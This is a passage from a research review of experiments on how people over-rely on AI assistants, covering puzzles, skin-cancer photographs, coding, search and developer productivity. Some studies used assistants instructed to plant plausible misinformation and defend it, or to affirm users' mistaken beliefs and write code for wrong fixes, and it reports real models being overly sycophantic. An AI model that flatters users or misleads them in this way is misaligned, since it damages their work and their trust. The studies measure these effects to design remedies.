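| Reminders of the payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
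| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment raised accuracy among people with the assistant by 5 to 7 percentage points, probably in part because they consulted it less. In the experiment with reminders, for example, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But payment did little to reverse the drop in "I don't know" answers. At that experiment's payment rates, people with the assistant would have lost about 36 cents over six questions and people without it about 3 cents, while someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

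Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the fall in "I don't know", because the advice was wrong. That is true of the outcomes of people's decisions, but less clearly true of the strategy behind them. Without payment, a wrong answer carried no greater penalty than declining. With payment, answering made sense for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong, and people with the assistant were about 74% confident on average. Given what they believed, most of them had good reason to answer. Their mistake was believing the assistant on a subject where they had little reason to suspect it.

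That belief would have served them better with a stronger model. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

### Cognitive surrender

In Shaw and Nave's (2026) experiments, half of the advice was right, so they could measure both what people lost by following wrong answers and what they gained by following right ones. In their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keep thinking about the whole.

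In one experiment, people attempted seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a racket and a ball cost £11 together, and the racket costs £10 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs £1, but it costs 50p. People could choose whether to consult an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. It had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

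In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% error rate after wrong advice overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People without the assistant were wrong 54% of the time. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done equally well, it caused roughly 26 extra errors per 100 puzzles on which its advice was wrong. Although the assistant was wrong half the time, people who had it got about 51% right overall, compared with 46% for people who did not.

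They were also more confident, averaging 77% against 65%, and their confidence did not clearly fall when they received more wrong answers. They seem to have had little idea how good the advice was.

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who would follow wrong advice. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while people who scored similarly high on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the assistant less, but were not clearly better at rejecting its mistakes when they did. In the second experiment, which gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle, trust again predicted who followed the advice, but reasoning scores did not. The time limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people told good advice from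 bad.

The third experiment, with 450 people, combined a bonus for right answers with immediate feedback on every answer. People given both rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than more sceptical of all advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. The feedback also exposed the assistant's errors within seconds, which few complex tasks do. Even with both, people got only 45.5% of puzzles right when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they solved without it.

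"Surrender" is a strong word for this behaviour, because the answers don't show how hard people thought. Someone who checks the assistant's reasoning and misses the flaw gives the same answer as someone who never checks. The improvement in the third experiment suggests that some participants could have caught more errors all along, but it doesn't show how many. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI can be the best choice when the AI is more accurate than the person.

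### Lay people, medical students and doctors

Knowing the subject might protect people from wrong advice better than a talent for puzzles does. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), from MIT, Columbia University and elsewhere, tested this with photographs of skin in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They used mistakes the AI had made on its own and chose the images so that every participant would see some of them.

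The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model offered a diagnosis for each photograph, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only this diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images. Participants could not ask questions, so the experiment tested how people respond to reading an AI's explanation, not to a full conversation with one.

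The AI raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The table gives the change in percentage points for two of the four kinds of help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Diagnosis and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations drew people towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, points out in Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that wrong answers did more harm than right answers did good. But the AI was right 10 times out of 12, so the average still rose: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7.

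The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph in their own words, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall.

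The doctors' steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were right only 11.5% of the time and their score had little room to fall. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis followed bad advice without lowering the score. Lay people started at about 70% and had only two options, so their score fell whenever they gave up a right answer to follow the AI.

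A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues called a participant deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors (p = 0.037). This suggests that expertise gives some protection. But the definition also includes people who reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and then give a different wrong one, which less skilled people will do more often. Counting how often each group adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be more convincing.

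The doctors' resistance also depended on when they saw the advice. Among those who received written explanations, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher if the AI's answer came before their own. Xu's explanation, in Zewe's article, is that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the same text to form an opinion. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first is more like the non-expert. This may also help explain why GPT-4 misled some management consultants in their own field.

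### Over-reliance in clicks and keystrokes

A puzzle or a photograph calls for one answer, but people writing a longer text can accept some errors and correct others. Liu and colleagues recorded how 77 people from two universities worked on three more realistic tasks. Each task had a 15-minute limit, which applied to each round of the ranking task. The researchers instructed the assistant, which ran on GPT-4, to include plausible misinformation and to stand by it when challenged. They reported that some users hesitated over false information and then accepted it.

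In the first task, people ranked objects by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, and the assistant gave a wrong ranking. In the second, they summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and the assistant altered 11 facts. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the assistant gave up to 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. For the last two tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in the final text. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the assistant.

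A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software split the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar windows. The researchers used these groups to identify five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three times a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
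| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Not found | Read the task page closely at the start |
| Returning to the assistant | Ranking | Looked again for each object | Read the answer, then ranked the objects alone |
| Finding and editing text | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Went to particular places and changed the wording |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused, wrote and rewrote a question, then accepted the answer | Not found |

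Some of these patterns are almost the same as the outcome. Someone who pastes a paragraph with three errors and edits nothing will hand in three errors, so frequent pasting is closer to over-reliance itself than to an early warning of it. Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before any error can enter the text. But careful people may both read the task first and avoid over-reliance, in which case making everyone read the task first would change little.

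The statistical evidence is only suggestive. The software found 154 groups of similar windows. Of these, 54 passed the researchers' checks on separate data, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. If the 54 tests were independent, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, far fewer than 18. But the tests were far from independent, because neighbouring windows overlapped almost completely and the same people appeared in many groups. Each window was also assigned the person's score for the whole task, so the analysis can't show that an error slipped through during that window.

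The hesitation pattern is based on nine people. The log shows only a pause, followed by typing and deleting. The idea that they doubted the assistant comes partly from what participants wrote afterwards. One described arguing with GPT until "it convinced me". Asking participants to think aloud might have given better evidence, but in pilot tests people stopped talking when unsupervised and found the task more demanding when supervised.

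Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. The patterns they found are better used as ideas to test on new people and tasks than as a way to identify careless users.

### When the assistant is usually right

Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct. There is some reason to think people would then follow wrong answers at least as often. Most participants in these experiments received no feedback, so they could not easily tell how unreliable the assistant was and may have treated it like the assistants they already knew. People who have long received good answers have even less reason to be suspicious. The students in Skitka's study, for example, followed most of the wrong recommendations from a flight-simulator aid that was usually right.

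Other differences, though, suggest that people would follow wrong advice less often outside these experiments. People making a decision that matters to them have more at stake than 10 cents, and they may have time to look elsewhere or ask someone. A real assistant may also correct itself when a user objects, unlike the one in the log study.

The overall harm generalizes to other settings much less well than people's tendency to follow the advice, because the harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the first puzzle experiment, people gained about 25 points when the assistant was right and lost about 14 when it was wrong. With those gains and losses, the assistant raises the average score as long as it is right more than 36% of the time. For lay people reading written explanations of skin photographs, the threshold is about 61%. If the AI in that experiment had been right 98% of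 the time, with the same gains and losses per photograph, it would have raised their accuracy by almost 13 points.

However, an average score counts every mistake equally, even when some cost far more than others. Suppose someone would make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions working alone, but only ten with an assistant whose advice they always accept. Every mistake costs £10 except one of those ten, which costs £5,000, so their mistakes with the assistant cost £5,090 in total. If they would have avoided the £5,000 mistake alone, their 100 mistakes would have cost £1,000, and the assistant has left them £4,090 worse off. If they would have made it anyway, their 100 mistakes would have cost £5,990, and the assistant has saved them £900.

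An average can hide this difference, as it does for the skin photographs. Missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than worrying about a harmless mole, but the accuracy score counts each as one error. Half the photographs showed melanomas and half showed harmless moles. The AI improved lay people's accuracy by about 6 points overall and about 11 points on harmless moles, so their accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about 1 point.

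## Experiments that change the assistant or train the user

To make people less likely to follow wrong advice, some researchers have changed how an assistant answers, and others have changed how people work with it. Either approach can backfire if people who become more suspicious of wrong answers also reject more of the right ones.

### A chatbot that agrees and a chatbot that corrects

Bo and colleagues tested the effect of sycophancy in a 2025 experiment with two chatbots. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student repaired two programs with four planted faults each, using a different chatbot for each program and working for 10 to 15 minutes on each. One program used a random forest to predict who earns a high income. The other predicted which wines are good using logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature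 a weight.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and answered each question in two steps. First, a separate model, given the solutions and a list of common mistakes, read the question and noted what the student seemed to believe and what they had got wrong. The chatbot then received these notes and wrote the reply. The more agreeable chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs, never correct them, and supply code for a wrong method if the student asked for it. The less agreeable chatbot had no such instructions, and the researchers found that GPT-4.1 tended to correct the mistakes in the notes without being told to.

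Suppose a student working on the income program asks, "Should I scale the features?" As in the gym example, scaling would not help, and the separate model lists the idea as a mistake. The agreeable chatbot then calls scaling a good idea and writes the code. The student runs it, sees little change and may spend several more minutes adjusting it. The less agreeable chatbot explains that scale isn't the problem and might suggest looking at how few high earners are in the data. The same question would have been a good one for the wine program, whose most serious fault was badly scaled features.

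The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

(student's F1 − original F1) / (repaired F1 − original F1)

On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's score with the less agreeable chatbot and 5% with the more agreeable one. For example, if the faulty program scored 0.10 and the fully repaired one 0.50, a student who reached 0.30 would have achieved 50%. The 95% interval for the difference between the chatbots, calculated from the reported test, is roughly 17 to 72 percentage points. Results with the more agreeable chatbot varied so much that some students must have made their program worse.

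Students asked both chatbots a similar share of mistaken questions and relied on both about equally often. But with the agreeable chatbot, they spent significantly more time over-relying (p = 0.0004) and less time acting on good advice (p = 0.004), as shares of their total time. The exact p-values are doubtful because the test is meant for counts of separate events, not shares of time. Recording only how often students used the advice would not have revealed this difference.

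One student asked the agreeable chatbot a mistaken question about the wine program and received irrelevant code. The student took the code as a sign of being on the right track and spent several turns trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

Correction didn't always work either. Another student told the less agreeable chatbot that the income model could not be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data) because it had only six features. The chatbot corrected this, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

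The researchers also measured the students' mental models, meaning their beliefs about what was wrong with the program and what would fix it. Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less agreeable chatbot made them more confident in the correct statements and less confident in the incorrect ones, while the agreeable one had no clear effect. The number of statements they judged correctly did not clearly differ between the chatbots, so the main change was in confidence.

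### Who noticed, and how far the result goes

Few students realised that one chatbot was agreeing with them. In the interviews, seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreeableness, five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed nothing. Bo and colleagues combine the last two groups when they report that 71% detected no difference. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but felt that the less agreeable one offered more alternatives and left them with a better program. Some blamed themselves for the agreeable chatbot's poor advice. One thought it had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open questions.

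The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of sycophancy in ordinary use. The less agreeable chatbot was unusually good at correcting the user's mistakes because it had a list of them, prepared by a model that had seen the solutions. A normal assistant doesn't get such a list. The other chatbot was unusually bad at correcting mistakes because of its instructions. No group used plain GPT-4.1, so the results don't show whether an ordinary assistant would be closer to the 49% or the 5%.

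The researchers also urged students to state their own theories when asking for help. In pilot tests, students who made requests like "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed few of their beliefs, and the two chatbots behaved much the same. Sycophancy is therefore mainly a risk for people who lead the assistant with a wrong idea. In the earlier study of eight students, those who led the assistant tended to do better, but that habit could hurt them if the assistant is too agreeable.

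Ordinary assistants tend to agree too much, at least about personal matters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. Neither case shows how often assistants confirm mistakes in technical work, since a model that approves of how someone treated a friend may not approve of a faulty repair.

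### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Making an assistant less agreeable helps only if the assistant can recognise the user's mistake. When the assistant is wrong, users need a way to find out. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The participants looked for sources to check details, and treated contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

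In August 2024, the researchers tested these features on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each one, they saw a prepared answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

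| Theta's answer came with | Followed it when wrong | Rejected it when right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Both | 77% | 20% |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly. Many people would therefore have picked the wrong answer even without Theta, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the high rates.

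Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources alone made people less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones. If Theta is right half the time, sources alone give the best overall accuracy, about 53%, compared with 51% for sources with an explanation. But if Theta were right 90% of the time and people responded to right and wrong answers as they did here, accuracy would be 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources improves accuracy once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time.

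People opened at least one link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included links. When Theta gave no explanation, people spent about 11 seconds longer on a question with sources if its answer was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong. They probably spent some of that time sorting out conflicts, since 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. But seeing sources also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. The links in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links that only look convincing could raise confidence without helping people find errors.

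People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was none. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one for the Brazil question, for example, gave the answer as "yes" but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

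This result depends on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The explanations were also short and needed no specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that assistants could highlight contradictions for users, which might help in a long technical answer where a novice would miss them. Highlighting contradictions would not help with a missing step, which Park and colleagues found readers were much less likely to notice.

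### Highlighting doubtful figures

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, marked uncertain figures in the answer itself. In their first experiment, from spring 2023, 90 people used either ordinary web search or a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5 to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length.

The AI tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and on easy pairs its users were about as accurate as those with web search. On a harder pair, where the model tended to confuse cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down, 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with web search. None of the people who got a wrong answer from the tool tried to check it with another query.

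In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool that ran on GPT-3. For one group, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For a second group, it also marked the more probable measurements in green. A third group saw plain text.

| Display | Correct on the hard pair |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

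Accuracy on the easy pairs was high in all three groups, so there was no sign that highlighting made people reject good answers. Highlighting also encouraged people to check answers when they needed to. Among people with highlighting who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on an easy pair and 15 of 31 did so on the hard one. Only 2 of the 19 comparable people with plain text did so on either pair.

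Highlighting greatly improved people's accuracy, but only from well below chance to about chance (50%), because around half of them still acted on the first answer.

The conditions also favoured highlighting. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query about the hard pair. Low confidence therefore usually meant a real error, and asking again usually produced the right figure. In terms of the cost-benefit account of checking, a check took little effort and was likely to expose the error. For a novice with a faulty program, checking is rarely easy or likely to expose the error.

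### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in one experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from a US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers deliberately chose advice that was often wrong.

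One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns show how often people would correctly follow or reject the advice if the advice were right 50% or 90% of the time and they kept responding in the same way.

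| Version | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right choices at 50% | Right choices at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 57% | 53% |
| Hidden answer | 37% | 42% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and hidden answers clearly reduced over-reliance, but under-reliance was higher in both groups. This trade-off is worthwhile when half the advice is wrong, but people would do better with plain advice when 90% of it is right. On the logic questions, the increases in under-reliance could be due to chance, so the disadvantage compared with plain advice is possible but not established.

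For the jars, hiding the answer cut over-reliance from 85% to 57% but raised under-reliance from 9% to 33%, if any noticeable move towards the advice counts as reliance. People had to finish the calculation to find out what the advice was, and many seem to have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

The reminder was the only remedy that made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. The evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers did not correct for the 36 comparisons in the main results. Each participant also saw the reminder at most four times. The researchers point out that someone who sees it under every answer for months may stop reading it.

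Highlighting seems to have worked better for the cars than for the logic questions. In the car experiment, it marked the wrong number, which people could look up again. In a logical argument, a model may assign a low probability to some words even when the reasoning is sound, and a high probability to every word of a bad argument. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a programming study in which highlighting worked better when it marked code that people were likely to edit than when it marked code to which the model had assigned a low probability.

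People also judged their own choices poorly. On the logic questions, they gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after making the right choice. The reminder was again the exception. With it, people gained less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice.

### Making people do part of the work

Asking people to answer before they see the advice is itself a remedy for over-reliance, because it gives them their own answer to compare with the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson did this in every group, so their experiment can't show how much it helped. It may have lowered over-reliance in all of them, in which case people who go straight to the assistant over-rely more than these results suggest.

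Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested a longer form of this friction on novice programmers in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code for Enhanced Learning*. They designed seven ways to make learners engage with AI-generated code, tried them on 82 people, then refined the best ones and tested those on another 42. The most effective technique took learners through the problem step by step and had them explain what needed to be done at each step before the assistant revealed the code.

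With such a technique, a novice can't paste in a whole program without thinking about its parts. A novice who asked for scaling in the gym program would have to explain what scaling was meant to achieve, which might expose the mistake. But the assistant would still need to recognise a bad explanation. An agreeable assistant could accept it and reveal the useless code anyway.

The researchers judged the techniques partly by how well learners could later solve similar problems without AI. That is a good test of learning, but it doesn't show whether the extra steps would help someone who only wants one working program. Such a person might skip them or switch to a faster assistant.

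### Training the user

Training would be more useful than a special interface if people could apply the skill with any assistant. The sycophancy experiment weakly suggests that experience with chatbots helps. The agreeable chatbot lowered the accuracy of students' beliefs by about 22 points on the 200-point confidence scale among less frequent chatbot users, but apparently by only about 4 points among the heaviest users. The estimated difference is only about twice its standard error. Students were also not randomly assigned to be heavy users, so those who were may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in computing.

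Experience did not help students notice the sycophancy. In the interviews, they described several ways they deal with agreeable chatbots in everyday use. Some asked "are you sure?" repeatedly, with little success. Two always asked for alternatives or for the weaknesses of their ideas. One had changed ChatGPT's settings to make it put honesty first, but found that it still mostly agreed. Training could teach these habits, but Bo and colleagues did not test whether any of them work.

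Practice with feedback has better support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed more of a coding agent's silent defects after seeing their results on earlier tasks. But everyone received the feedback, so practice alone or easier defects in the later tasks could explain some of the improvement.

A good trial of training needs four groups, which receive the training, the assistant, both or neither. Suppose people score 30 with neither, 40 with training alone and 50 with the assistant alone. If those with both score 60, training has added 10 points whether or not people have the assistant. It has taught them the subject, but not how to use the assistant better. If those with both score 75, training has added 25 points for people with the assistant and only 10 for the rest, which suggests that it also helped them get more from the assistant. If a trial trained only people with the assistant,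 researchers could not tell whether the training had also improved how they used it.

### How the remedies compare

The table gives the change in percentage points for each remedy, compared with a plain answer. A minus sign means fewer mistakes.

| Remedy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +5 | −11 | Up to 10 seconds per question |
| Sources | −10 | −6 | 11 to 30 seconds per question |
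| Reminder to verify, logic questions | −12 | −5 | Little |
| Highlighting, logic questions | −18 | +14 | Moderate |
| Hidden answer, logic questions | −19 | +8 | The most of the three |
| Highlighting, hard car pair | −27 to −32 (wrong choices) | No clear change on easy pairs | Usually another query |

These numbers aren't directly comparable because the tasks and definitions differ. On the logic questions, switching from one wrong answer to another counted as over-reliance. In the experiment with factual questions, people gave only one answer, so the experiment could not detect switching.

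The less agreeable chatbot is missing from the table because its main result was a share of the possible improvement in the program. It is the only change to the assistant here that researchers tested on novices doing a complex task. It took students no extra time, since they had the same time limit with both chatbots. Researchers also tested the step-by-step technique on novices, but with programming exercises. In the tests of the other remedies, members of the public answered short questions with a known answer, which a single link or a second query could be enough to find.

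The best-supported finding is that explanations increase over-reliance. Kim and colleagues cite many earlier experiments in which explanations made people follow an AI more often even when it was wrong, including a small fact-checking study by Si and colleagues that used language models. The written explanations in the skin cancer experiment had the same effect. The maze experiments are an exception, because the explanation made the error visible. Si and colleagues also found that contradictions reduced over-reliance.

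Evidence for the other remedies is weaker. Highlighting has given mixed results. Bo, Wan and Anderson cite a classroom study in which a reminder reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance, but in their own experiment it clearly improved people's judgement on only one of two tasks. The evidence that sources help comes from a single large experiment with good links, and the sycophancy result comes from a study of 24 students at one university.

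The assistants in these experiments ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, and newer models make fewer mistakes. As wrong answers become rarer, a warning that makes people more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong, does less good and more harm. Remedies will need to direct people's doubt to the few answers that are likely to be wrong, and to those where a mistake would have serious consequences.

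## What users believe they gained and what they keep without the assistant

People often misjudge how much an assistant is helping them, which makes it harder to decide when to doubt it. The clearest evidence comes from a trial in which METR timed experienced programmers and asked them how much time they thought AI had saved.

### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025, METR had 16 developers work on 246 tasks from established open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

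| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The developers expected to be 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would contradict their belief that they had been faster.

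The trial shows that even developers who know the work well can misjudge how much time AI saves them. One likely reason is that a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. These developers were not novices, so the trial doesn't show that AI slows down people who are new to a task.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

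Becker and colleagues think the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Withholding a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the average time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 22%, but a trial without those two tasks would measure 5%.

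Developers may be better at judging where AI helps than how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second trial, estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may add little to the project.

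The tools had improved greatly since the first trial, so its results don't refute these reports. But METR's own staff, who knew that beliefs and measurements had differed in that trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

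Researchers are finding it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI for comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which everyone had AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model. Participants with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. They were about 1.8 times as fast, but the pilot doesn't show how much either model helped compared with no AI, or whether people now judge their time savings more accurately.

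### Overestimated scores

People also misjudge how well they have done with an assistant. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 reasoning questions from a US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per question. Afterwards they estimated their own score, what they would have scored without AI, and what ChatGPT would have scored alone.

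| | Actual score out of 20 | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 9.5 (earlier sample) | 11.6 |
| Person with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 | 17.7 |

Participants overestimated their own score by 3.5 points, but they estimated ChatGPT's help more accurately. They believed it had added 4.9 points, and a comparison with 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study suggests it added about 3.5. Their largest error was about ChatGPT's own score, which they overestimated by four points. They thought it would get nearly 18 out of 20 right, so they had good reason to expect a high score from following it.

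Participants' confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right, averaging 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Aalto University's news release about the study, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, warns that stopping after one prompt makes ChatGPT less useful than people realise. People who stop there also have fewer chances to notice a contradiction.

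Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which included its own group without AI. They paid participants for accurate estimates of their scores, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

The first study also found that people with more technical understanding of AI overestimated themselves more, but the link was weak (r = 0.21) and explained only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People who rated themselves as better at critically evaluating AI or at using it in practice did not clearly overestimate more. None of these three kinds of AI literacy was clearly linked to higher scores.

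Assistants don't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test, and every group underestimated its score on average. People who had practised without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and people who had practised with a plain assistant by 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance.

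### When belief changes with experience

In the Active Site trial, novices did eight weeks of laboratory work, some with assistants and some without. Hong and colleagues found that between week 2 and week 8, participants with assistants became less convinced that the assistants were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that having one would have helped.

The researchers attribute the change in opinion to the limits of the assistants rather than to general disappointment. The tasks were hard for everyone, but the two groups reported similar frustration and effort. The novelty may also have worn off. Participants without assistants didn't run into those limits, so nothing corrected their expectations, and they could imagine that an assistant would have solved whatever problem they were stuck on.

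Clear feedback on failure probably made the difference. A participant who assembled the wrong pieces of DNA could send the product for sequencing and learn within 24 hours that it was wrong. After several such failures, it is hard to keep believing the advice was good. People answering the law school questions got no such feedback, and ChatGPT's answers looked equally finished whether they were right or wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research that links shallow self-evaluation to a lack of feedback.

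Feedback on failure would not have corrected the developers' mistake, however, because their programs could work perfectly and still have taken longer to write with AI than without it. To correct a belief about time saved, people need a comparison, such as the average time for similar tasks with and without the assistant.

The laboratory participants lacked that comparison too, so their falling opinion of the assistants was not necessarily more accurate. They saw that the advice often failed, but not that people without assistants were slightly behind them at most steps. A user can learn, rightly, to distrust individual answers and still underestimate how much the assistant helps overall.

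### Tests after the assistant is gone

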